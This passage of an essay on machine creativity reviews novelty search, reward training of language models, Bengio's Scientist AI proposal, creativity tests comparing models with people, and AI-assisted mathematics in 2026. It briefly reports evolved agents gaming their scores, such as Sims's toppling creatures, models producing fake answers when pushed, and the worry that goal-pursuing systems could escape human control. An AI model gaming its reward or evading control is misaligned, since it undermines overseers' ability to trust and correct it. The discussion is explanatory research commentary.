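A narrow goal restricts a system differently, by affecting which candidates a search keeps and builds on. The best-known evidence that this can stifle invention comes from *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), in which Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze to a fixed point. The robot had six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the rough direction of the goal. The program tested each network, bred new ones from those with the best scores, and stopped after 250,000 tests if none had succeeded.

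The natural way to score the robot is by its final straight-line distance from the goal. But in the hard maze, some dead ends came close to the goal, while the real route first led away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end scored well, and any small change that sent it back out lowered its score. Lehman and Stanley call a problem like this *deceptive*.

Novelty search uses the goal only to check whether a robot has arrived. It scores each robot by how different its behaviour is from what the search has already seen. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is

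*ρ*(*x*) = (1 / *k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)]

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are the *k* behaviours most similar to *x*. The program looks for these among the current robots and in an archive of earlier ones that were very novel when they appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it stopped, and the distance was the squared straight-line distance between two stopping places. Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15.

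In an invented example with *k* = 3, one robot stops in a dead end 10 units from the goal, and its nearest predecessors stopped 1, 2 and 2 units from it. Its novelty is (1 + 4 + 4) / 3, or 3. Another robot stops in an unvisited corner 60 units from the goal, and its nearest predecessors stopped 5, 6 and 7 units from it, so its novelty is about 37. A search that rewards closeness to the goal scores the first robot higher, while novelty search scores the second higher. Once several robots have stopped in that corner, stopping there also scores low, and only robots that stop somewhere new score highly.

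In Clearer Thinking's *AI creativity and love (with Joel Lehman)* (2023), Joel Lehman describes how rewarding robots for reaching new places leads to skill. At first, a robot earns a good score by crashing into a wall that no robot has hit before. Once there are no new walls to hit, a robot has to steer around them to end up anywhere new.

The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal. As a control, Lehman and Stanley gave the networks random scores.

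| Score | Easier maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

A later passage in the paper gives 4 successes instead of 3 for closeness in the hard maze. In the easier maze, the search for closeness always succeeded but needed three times as many tests as novelty search. Novelty search also did better with a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Its robots travelled an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected for distance.

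The maze result doesn't show that pursuing a single score prevents invention, because novelty is a single score too. The robots went wrong because straight-line distance is a misleading measure of progress in a maze. Distance along the corridors would have led them the right way. Lehman and Stanley have a good answer, which is that a researcher can measure that distance only by already knowing the way through. That is easy to find out for a maze, but nobody knows it for an unsolved scientific problem.

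### Stanley's argument about ambitious goals

Kenneth Stanley argues much more broadly that the *stepping stones* to an ambitious result, meaning the earlier discoveries it depends on, often look nothing like the result. Someone who keeps only what resembles the goal will therefore discard them. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* states as a rule for search programs that the more ambitious the objective, the less a score based on it helps guide the search.

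Stanley got the idea from Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by choosing which ones will have offspring. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how he was breeding variants of an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like the wheels of a car. A few generations later he had a recognisable car. If he had set out to breed a car, he would have had no reason to choose an alien face.

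*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), which draws heavily on Stanley, adds the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. Such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and they leave out the exploration that led nowhere. People have also announced ambitious goals and then met them, such as landing on the Moon. A defender of Stanley could reply that most of the stepping stones to the Moon were already in place by 1961. But then the advice to abandon goals applies only when the stepping stones are not in place, and it can be hard to tell whether they are.

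Stanley thinks that intelligence itself requires *open-endedness*, by which he means continuing to pursue interesting things for their own sake. Budd and Scarfe also report a more formal definition from a 2024 paper by a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind. Under this definition, an open-ended system produces a series of things that are novel and learnable for some observer. They are novel if an observer who has stopped learning finds them harder and harder to predict, and learnable if studying more of the series makes an observer better at predicting what comes next. Television static doesn't meet this definition because studying it doesn't improve predictions, and a clock doesn't because an observer soon has nothing left to learn.

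A system with a narrow goal can meet this definition. A Go program that improves by playing itself has no goal except winning, but it keeps finding moves that would baffle a player who stopped studying years ago, and a player who studies its games can learn from them. The program meets the definition for as long as it keeps improving in ways a player can follow.

### Where novelty search fails

The right-hand column of the table shows novelty search's main weakness. With two outer walls removed, a robot could wander into the empty space outside the maze, where it could always stop somewhere new without learning to steer around anything. Novelty search succeeded in only 5% of these runs. Searching for closeness to the goal was no better, so a method can fail here whether or not it uses the goal to guide its search.

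Novelty search failed in the open maze because there was an endless supply of easy novelty that had nothing to do with the task. The size of the space of behaviours is not enough to explain the failure. In another test, Lehman and Stanley kept the outer walls and recorded the robot's position 200 times in each run, so that each behaviour was a list of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly. They suggest this is because their program starts with very simple networks and adds connections gradually, so it tries simple, regular ways of moving before chaotic ones.

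Most creative work has this problem, as Boden's point about random combinations of words suggests. Lehman said in the Clearer Thinking interview that an ideal novelty search would use a trained scientist's sense of which differences are interesting. Without that sense, he said, a programmer has to choose a measure that captures something worthwhile about the domain.

Novelty search therefore still relies on human judgement. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they stopped, which meant deciding that location matters and that, say, speed does not. When they instead rewarded only unusual distances from the goal, 11 of 40 runs succeeded. Two robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so the program treated them as the same and missed intermediate steps to a solution.

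Novelty search also applies no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results with an ordinary objective-based search, or rewarding both novelty and progress toward the objective. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better than pursuing an objective.

### Surprises from narrow goals

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures toward fixed goals report that the results often surprise them, which suggests that a fixed goal does not confine a search to obvious solutions. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 of their stories.

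In one experiment, simulated organisms had to follow a trail of food. They could sense whether there was food beneath them and whether they needed to turn to stay on the trail, but not where the trail ended. They gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it, so the researchers expected the best possible organism to take one step too many at the end and incur a small penalty. But one organism got a perfect score. It had evolved a way to count its steps and stopped exactly at the end of the trail. The researchers hadn't asked for or rewarded counting, although a fixed count presumably wouldn't have helped on a trail of another length.

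Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The goal was to reach a lamp. A well-known design connects the left sensor to the right wheel and the right sensor to the left wheel. If the lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the robot swings towards the lamp. Watson and Ficici let evolution set the strength of each connection and wondered whether it would arrive at this design.

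Instead, some robots backed into the light, and others spun in loops that drifted towards it. Unlike the classic design, spinning kept working at high motor speeds, although it looks wasteful. It also coped better with small differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often. Watson and Ficici found that the classic design needs a delicate balance of settings, whereas a great many combinations make a robot spin. The search therefore found spinning, which surprised people because they had a tidier design in mind.

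A surprising solution isn't always a useful one. Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that toppled over, some turning a somersault to travel further. They were new, surprising and high-scoring, but useless as walkers. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

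These stories show that a search with one fixed goal can find things its designers hadn't thought of. They don't show how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. And some of the surprises came from methods that seek variety. One program looked for a simulated six-legged robot's fastest gait for every possible pattern of foot contact, including none at all. Its designers had assumed that the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

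Even a search that favours fitter candidates can sometimes get past a dead end. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied how digital organisms evolve the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal, the hardest task in their simulated world. About half the populations evolved it. In two cases, one mutation halved the organism's fitness, and a later mutation built on it to complete the ability. Nearly every run that pursued the goal in the maze failed, so the result depends a good deal on how large the setbacks are and how long a weaker candidate survives.

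### Training on mathematics and code

Developers reward language models heavily for correct answers in mathematics and programming. If narrow goals make a system one-sided, this training should be making the models worse at everything else.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models and found that most of those good at mathematics had not improved in other areas. To find out why, they used two methods to train the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One was imitation of a stronger model's worked solutions, and the other was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

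The original model averaged 45.7 out of 100 on four tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation and following instructions. After imitation it scored 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the style of the solutions it had copied. After reinforcement learning it scored 53.2, and it also improved on every test of science, medicine, programming and planning. The subject matter was equally narrow in both cases, so the drop after imitation must have come from the way the model learned.

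*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported less consistent results. The researchers trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on mathematics problems from the same project. This time, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's scores for following instructions (from 66.2 to 59.6) and using software tools (from 30.9 to 22.7), but it raised Gemma's score for using tools from 43.3 to 52.6.

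Cheng and colleagues explain this by dividing the model's process of answering into choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to use strategies that work in mathematics, including on other tasks it treats as similar. Performance on those tasks improves if the strategies also work there and declines if the tasks need a strategy that training has made rare. The result depends partly on which strategies the model tended to use before training.

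To see how strategies changed, they had a language model group Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy, with 16 answers to each question from before training and 16 from after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to that question. One programming problem was to find where one pattern occurs near another in a text. All 16 original answers compared the positions pair by pair, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which finds a place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

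Such strategies may not be new to the model. If the original model used a strategy in 1% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would have an 85% chance of missing it. But the result shows that training can narrow the range of approaches a model uses and, on some questions, bring out one it hardly ever used before.

Neither study tested imaginative writing, but Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) did in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*. They found that several models trained mainly for mathematics were poor at both conversation and creative writing. Their own models, trained on about 7,500 ordinary requests with rewards based on human preferences, beat the mathematics-trained models by 10 to 25 points on average across the conversation and writing tests.

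This doesn't prove that mathematics drives out imagination, because the mathematical models may never have learned to write well. They were also trained with different mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show the effect of either. Other results from Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that training matters a lot. A small Llama model scored 55.0 for creative writing at first, 78.7 after learning from 6,000 example answers, and 84.3 after reinforcement learning on ordinary requests.

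Their models wrote out their reasoning before answering. This step, which might seem the most "logical" part of the method, made little difference to creative writing. It changed the scores of four models by between −3.3 and +4.8 points compared with matched models that answered directly.

A narrow goal can even improve writing if it exercises a useful skill. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) reports on three small Qwen models trained with rewards on a word-association task. All three got better at writing stories, solving practical problems creatively and understanding humour, though another language model did much of the judging. But on a separate word test, the variety of the smallest model's vocabulary fell by half. The training apparently improved individual answers but made the set of answers less varied, which is the usual risk of reward training.

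Skills can also carry over between two logical domains. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that practised only on puzzles, first from examples and then with rewards. Given 32 attempts at each problem, it went from solving 16% of a set of hard mathematics problems to 36%. This is evidence that a model can learn something general from narrow practice. However, puzzles and olympiad mathematics are too alike for the result to show whether such skills would carry over to fiction.

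The models that these researchers trained themselves are all small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger models may be able to hold more skills at once. The evidence so far supports the worry that a model may lose some abilities its training doesn't exercise, though researchers can't yet reliably predict which ones. It doesn't support the stronger prediction that training on mathematics leaves a model capable only of logic.

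### Scientist AI

Some researchers want to remove AI systems' goals for safety reasons unrelated to creativity. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They fear that very capable systems that pursue goals in the world could escape human control. Scientist AI would explain the world without acting in it. One part, a world model, would generate theories to account for observations. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of uncertainty.

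This sounds like the logical machine of popular imagination, since it has no ambitions and only answers questions. But it still needs a strong generator. The standard rule for weighing theories, due to Thomas Bayes, is

probability of a theory given the data ∝ (prior probability of the theory) × (probability of the data if the theory is true)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a row of street trees is dying. A system considers drought, with a prior probability of 0.6, and a fungus, with 0.3. It then learns that the soil is wet, which has a probability of 0.1 under drought and 0.8 under the fungus. The products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the system gives the fungus a probability of 80%.

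Suppose the real cause is a leaking gas pipe, with a prior probability of 0.1 and a 0.8 probability of wet soil if there is a leak. If the system had considered a leak, it would have given the leak 21% and the fungus 63%, and somebody might have checked the pipe. The rule can compare the listed theories perfectly, but it can't add new ones. A Scientist AI that could only deduce would be confidently wrong whenever the true explanation was one it hadn't proposed.

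A system with no goals in the world would still have a narrow training goal, because developers would still have to train it to assign accurate probabilities. That goal is about as well defined as winning at Go. Its advantage is that it rewards giving weight to several theories when the evidence doesn't decide between them, whereas maximising an average reward favours the single best answer.

The design leaves people to choose more of the questions. A user could ask which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, and the system could work that out without wanting to know the answer. Stanley would probably consider this a serious loss, since he thinks discovery depends on pursuing whatever looks interesting. A researcher working with the system could supply that curiosity, or another program could keep asking it questions. But a program that chose its own questions and acted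 on the answers would bring back some of the agency that Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid. Their paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system, so any estimate of how inventive such a machine would be is still a guess.

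## How models compare with people on creative tasks

Researchers now give language models creativity tests that psychologists designed for people. Most of these tests measure *divergent thinking*, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. Recent models often score at least as well as the average person. It is less clear what such a score means for a program, or whether it predicts how well the program can write a story or plan research.

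### Ten unrelated words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. To score a list, a program looks up a *vector* for each word, a list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near it in a very large collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the words are. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the words have little to do with each other. The score is

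100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Jay Olson, who developed the test, explains in University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that cat and dog are close together, while cat and thimble are further apart. Suppose somebody names only cat, dog and thimble, and the similarity is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for each of the other two pairs. The average similarity is 0.33, so the score is 67. If they replace dog with galaxy and the three similarities become 0.1, 0.15 and 0.05, the score rises to 90. A full list of ten words has 45 pairs.

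In the older Alternate Uses Task, participants list unusual uses for a common object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Human judges usually rate the answers, which is slow and partly a matter of taste. The DAT takes about two minutes and needs no judges, so researchers can give it to very large numbers of people.

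### Two large comparisons

*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Wang, Shen, Uzzi and colleagues, 2026, Nature Human Behaviour) compared DAT answers from 9,198 people with 215,542 answers from language models. People scored slightly higher on average, according to a summary in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026).

The lead was very small. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in Wang and Shen's university magazine, gives an average of about 79 for both people and models. People's scores ranged from about 35 to 95, compared with 70 to 85 for the models. Shen told the magazine that the equal averages made sense because language models learn from human data. That can't be the whole explanation, since models trained on human text get quite different scores from one another.

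*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared DAT scores from 100,000 people with scores from 500 answers by each model. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Google's GeminiPro matched it, and the other models in the main comparison fell below it. In a wider group of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025, several scored above the human average. None matched the average for the top half of people, and the gap was larger still for the top tenth.

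That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top half of people by the same scores they then averaged, and some people get into the top half with a lucky list. They didn't select the best half of each model's answers in the same way. The range of scores in Wang's study is better evidence that the most creative people are ahead, because people reached about 95 and models only about 85. Models can score higher than that, though. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.5, its average score was 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores.

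The two studies averaged different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether models beat the average person. Wang's study combined answers from several AI systems into a single figure of 79, so weak models can offset strong ones. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues calculated a separate average for each model. Their results also varied between versions of the same model, with GPT-4-turbo scoring well below the earlier GPT-4.

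The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The average person scored about 79 in Wang's study and 80.86 in a sample of 26,585 people that Zhuo and colleagues used. In *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative than humans on divergent thinking tasks*, the human average was 76.95. A model that averages 79 would beat the average person in that last sample but not in Zhuo's. Scoring rules also differ. Zhuo and colleagues counted all ten words, whereas the original procedure counts only the first seven valid ones, as Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) point out in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*.

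We can't learn much about the models of 2026 from either of the two large studies. The newest model that Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested came out in June 2025. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) posted a preprint of their study, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, in September 2024. The preprint already drew on close to 200,000 model answers, so most of the models they tested are probably from 2024 or earlier.

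In a study published in October 2026, Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, collecting 700 answers from each. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 1.5 points higher, but the gains shrank as models got larger. The researchers found the same levelling off when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films. Some of the levelling off may come from the tests, because there is a limit to how unrelated ten words can be.

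Prompts also change the results. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher when they told it to vary the words' etymology, an instruction that gives the model a procedure to follow. A version of the Wang preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that scores fell when the researchers told models to answer as a creative genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie. When the researchers repeatedly asked for more creative answers, the models started giving fake ones.

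### Other tests of divergent thinking

Models usually beat the average person on other tests too. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that models scored higher in most independent comparisons, with gaps of about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.5 puts the average model answer above 69% of people, and 2.6 puts it above more than 99%. This wide range suggests that the size of the advantage depends heavily on the test and how researchers run it. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) similarly attributes much of the disagreement between studies to differences in method.

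How people compare with chatbots can depend on the instructions and time they are given. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* repeated a 2023 experiment with the Alternate Uses Task, in which chatbots had done better than people. The researchers thought the original instructions and time limit had put people at a disadvantage, so they also ran a version with both changed. In the new version, the chatbots still had the higher average, but their lead disappeared when the researchers compared only each participant's best answer. Someone who needs one good idea may care more about the best answer than the average.

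Some tests favour models because models know more facts. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) scored people and models on connecting ideas in three ways. People averaged lower than every model on all three. They produced a valid factual association 22% of the time, compared with 59% for the models. The difference was smaller for analogies (33% and 53%). The models tended to name people and places and connect them by facts such as who wrote what, while people used everyday objects and feelings. People might have scored closer to the models if they had used an encyclopedia.

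The result also depends on which people the models are tested against. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) compared models with ordinary American adults and professional actors on a word-association test. Twenty leading models did about as well as the ordinary adults, but the best people scored higher than the best models.

Better models don't always do better on these tests. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing, and mathematics and programming. The largest models led the smaller open ones by about 15% in writing and in mathematics and programming, but had no significant lead in divergent thinking. Models' novelty scores were also only weakly related to their other scores, and sometimes the models with more novel answers did worse on the other measures. These results make it hard to treat creativity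 as a single ability.

### Random words beat the models

A more basic problem with the DAT as a test for machines is that random words score well on it. Nakajima and colleagues compared models with a program that picks nouns at random from WordNet, a large dictionary database, and no model beat it at any temperature they tried. They used a newer kind of word vector because the usual ones can make rare words look more distant than they are. A 2023 study by Chen and Ding also found that random words generally scored highest.

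The DAT may be a good test for people even though a program can score highly on it by drawing random words from a dictionary. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that people who score highly on the DAT also tend to do well on the Alternate Uses Task and on some problem-solving tests. Someone who has to think of ten unrelated words probably searches their memory by moving from one subject to another, which may be useful for other creative work. The program does no such search, so its score isn't evidence of what else it can do. We can't assume that a test which predicts creativity in people also predicts it in a language model.

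The models were at least following the instructions, though, rather than producing random words. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues asked for any ten words, without saying that they should be different, every model scored lower than it did with the proper instructions. Nakajima and colleagues found that most models scored higher still when the prompt named the DAT and told them to maximise their score, so a model's score partly reflects its familiarity with the test.

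Nakajima and colleagues propose a version of the DAT in which the model gets a cue word and has to name ten nouns that are related to the cue but as different as possible from one another. For the cue "unity", the answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash included fragmentation, harmony and coalition. A program measures novelty as in the original DAT and appropriateness by how similar each word is to the cue, so random words now fail.

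Small, fast models generally gave more novel answers on this test, while larger and more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues suggest that further training makes answers more appropriate but less novel, though their comparison can't establish the cause. They call the smaller models more creative, but that conclusion depends partly on their scoring. A model meets the standard for appropriateness if its words fit the cue clearly better than random words do, and every model met it. After that, only novelty counts, so a model gets no extra credit for words that fit especially well.

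Eleven people also produced 99 lists in total. The smaller models were more like people in how varied their words were, while many advanced models chose words more closely related to the cue than people usually do. The sample of people is too small for a firm comparison, but the result fits the idea that advanced models are cautious on this test rather than short of associations.

### Different models, similar answers

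A model can score high on the DAT while repeating many of the same words across lists, because each list is scored separately. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4, the best model in their main comparison, used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists.

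Wang's study found a similar pattern across models. HKU Bulletin reports that when the researchers drew 1,000 words at random from the answers, the human sample contained 577 different words and the AI sample only 181.

One model repeating itself isn't surprising, since a person who took the test 500 times would probably reuse some words too. It is fairer to compare many models with many people, as Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did in a PNAS Nexus article, which Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought* summarises. They gave several creativity tests, including the DAT and the Alternate Uses Task, to people recruited online and to a wide range of models. A single model answer typically scored about as high as the average human answer, or higher. But answers from different models resembled one another much more than those from different people, even after the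 researchers controlled for other possible explanations.

Raising the temperature made the models' answers more varied, but they soon turned into gibberish. Wenger and Kenett conclude that switching to another company's model would do little to restore variety. Two people who ask different chatbots what to do with an old fork may well get the same suggestions.

Patel, Wenger and colleagues examined whether models are becoming more alike over time, using 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered 100 ordinary open-ended requests from the Infinity-Chat collection. *Artificial Hivemind*, the study that introduced Infinity-Chat, had found that models repeat themselves and give answers similar to those of other models.

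Patel and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and measured the distance between two answers as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they compared answers to the same prompt from models by different providers. The table gives approximate average distances for the oldest and newest groups.

| Prompts | Oldest models | Newest models |
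|---|---|---|
| Alternate uses | 0.50 | below 0.40 |
| Everyday requests | 0.34 | just above 0.32 |

Answers became noticeably more similar on alternate uses and slightly more similar on everyday requests. To check that the trend didn't depend on a few models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each provider. The distance between answers fell over time in every repetition, for both kinds of prompt.

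Some of the fall on the alternate uses task might come from how the models write their lists. Patel and colleagues made one vector from each model's whole list of uses, so two lists could look more alike because their length and layout are similar. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) guards against this by asking for short phrases and putting each one into the same sentence, "A potential use of the rope is ...", before comparing them. Patel and colleagues say future work should test the effect of response length and organisation.

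They also conclude that language models seem to be becoming less creative, but their measurements don't show this. The distance between two models' answers doesn't measure how creative either model is. If one model suggests using a shoe as a plant pot and another produces nonsense, their answers are far apart. If the second model improves and suggests a plant pot too, the distance falls. Similarly, two inventors who independently have the same brilliant idea are no less inventive, even though they have produced one idea between them instead of two.

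Similarity matters more when many people rely on the same kind of help. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had some writers use AI-generated ideas for their stories and others work alone. Patel and colleagues report that readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative and better written, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Training, as discussed earlier, partly explains why a model's own answers become less varied, but Doshi and Hauser's result shows that people's work can also become less varied when they use AI ideas.

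### Blind comparisons of stories

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared complete short stories by people and language models. The human stories were 100 responses to writing prompts on Reddit. Five models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3) wrote 20 stories each from other prompts in the same collection. People rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, and a language model also rated them. Neither was told who or what had written each story.

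| Quality | Human stories, rated by people | AI stories, rated by people | Human stories, rated by a model | AI stories, rated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the AI and human stories. They rated the AI stories significantly higher for authenticity and elaboration, but their ratings did not differ significantly on the other nine qualities. The authenticity result is striking because many people would expect authenticity to be a human strength. With 11 comparisons, though, one or two differences may look significant by chance.

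Given the uncertainty in the averages, the true difference in creativity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 points in people's favour to 0.36 in the models', so this doesn't prove that the stories were equally creative. The human writers were Reddit users and not necessarily professionals. The result suggests that these models can write a short story about as well as a keen amateur, which is a lower standard than Kasparov's, since he had a novelist in mind.

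People tend to do better than models in comparisons that examine originality more closely. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which models' short stories were fluent but less novel, surprising and varied than people's, according to both expert ratings and automatic measures. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) also found that people wrote more original texts on a demanding creative task, while the models' texts were more competent. It links people's originality partly to their use of "I", which may reflect a personal voice, but this explains only about 5% of the differences in originality.

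Poetry is harder to judge from these studies. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model, Vicuna, write haikus, film synopses and very short stories. A program scored them by how widely the words ranged in meaning. People's haikus and synopses scored higher than those of the two GPT models. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless claimed that models can surpass people in creative writing. The models' synopses did score higher on another measure, based on how unpredictable the text is. No human readers judged the haikus, so the scores don't show which poems were better.

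Tutone and colleagues give good reason to doubt such scores. Almost none of the seven automatic measures they calculated for their stories tracked people's judgments. The Creativity Index, which gives higher scores to text containing fewer phrases already on the web, had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Stories whose sentences varied more in meaning tended to get slightly lower ratings, perhaps because readers found them disjointed. A measure of how far apart the ideas in a text are could easily give a high score to a poem that changes subject in every line.

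A language model also did poorly as a judge. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so its ratings couldn't distinguish good AI stories from poor ones. Its surprise ratings for the human stories barely correlated with people's. Its creativity ratings were most closely tied to how much detail a story contained, whereas people's were tied to novelty, surprise and value.

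Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, so other models may do better. Hou and colleagues, for instance, checked their automatic judges against trained people before using them. But a developer who uses a poor judge to reward stories in training could train a model to write increasingly elaborate but unsurprising stories. The evaluator may limit these systems more than the generator does, as Boden expected.

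### Research ideas

Research is a useful test because an idea can turn out to be wrong. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, asked models to develop scientific ideas, find unconventional solutions to practical problems and write stories. At each step of an answer, a program took ten possible continuations from the model and grouped together those that meant the same thing. It then calculated

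−Σ *pᵢ* × log(*pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of the probability that belongs to group *i*. If every continuation makes the same point, the result is 0. With two equally likely groups it is about 0.69, and with five it is about 1.61. Rewording one idea ten times therefore doesn't raise the score.

Tan and colleagues checked this measure on 50 of the practical problems by asking people which of two models had the wider range of ideas. It matched people's answers moderately well, and better than simpler measures of variety did. In the study, larger and newer models didn't reliably consider a wider range of ideas, and some considered fewer. The comparison included several versions of Llama 3 and the older Vicuna, so we can't draw conclusions from it about the newest systems. Research ideas also need to work to be useful, however varied they are.

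In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had researchers who study language processing review research ideas without knowing which came from a model and which from other experts. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel. In a follow-up study, researchers carried out both kinds of ideas and wrote up the results for a new round of reviews. The scores for the model's ideas fell further than those for the human ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

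The first result therefore depended partly on reviewers judging untested proposals. A proposal can sound original because it leaves out the practical difficulties that made other researchers avoid the idea, and even expert reviewers may not notice until somebody tries it. When people tested the model's ideas, they turned out to be less valuable than they had looked, though no less new. A clever use for a brick could also turn out to be less useful than it sounds, but people who score the Alternate Uses Task don't test the suggested uses.

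## What the 2026 results in mathematics show about originality

In mathematics it is easier to tell a good idea from one that only sounds good, because a proof shows that the idea behind it worked. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous conjectures, so we can ask how original their ideas were without first arguing about whether those ideas were good.

A system may have contributed little to a correct proof it wrote if someone else chose the problem and explained how to approach it. The table gives short answers to four questions about four of the best-known results.

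| Result | Who chose the problem | Where the strategy came from | New concept? | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances, May | Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 | The model, using older ideas from number theory | No, but a new use for known tools | Outside mathematicians |
| Navier-Stokes, September | OpenAI, which tried several well-known problems | Two mathematicians' existing programme | The main approach already existed | Lean, according to OpenAI |
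| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, October | Number theorists posed it long ago | The model, partly using recent human techniques | No | Number theorists have unpacked it |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Levent Alpöge, who had dreamed of solving it since he was a student | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Not yet known | Lean and several independent checkers |

In all four cases, people had asked the question long before an AI system answered it, so these results provide little evidence about whether an AI system can find a question worth asking.

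### Counterexamples

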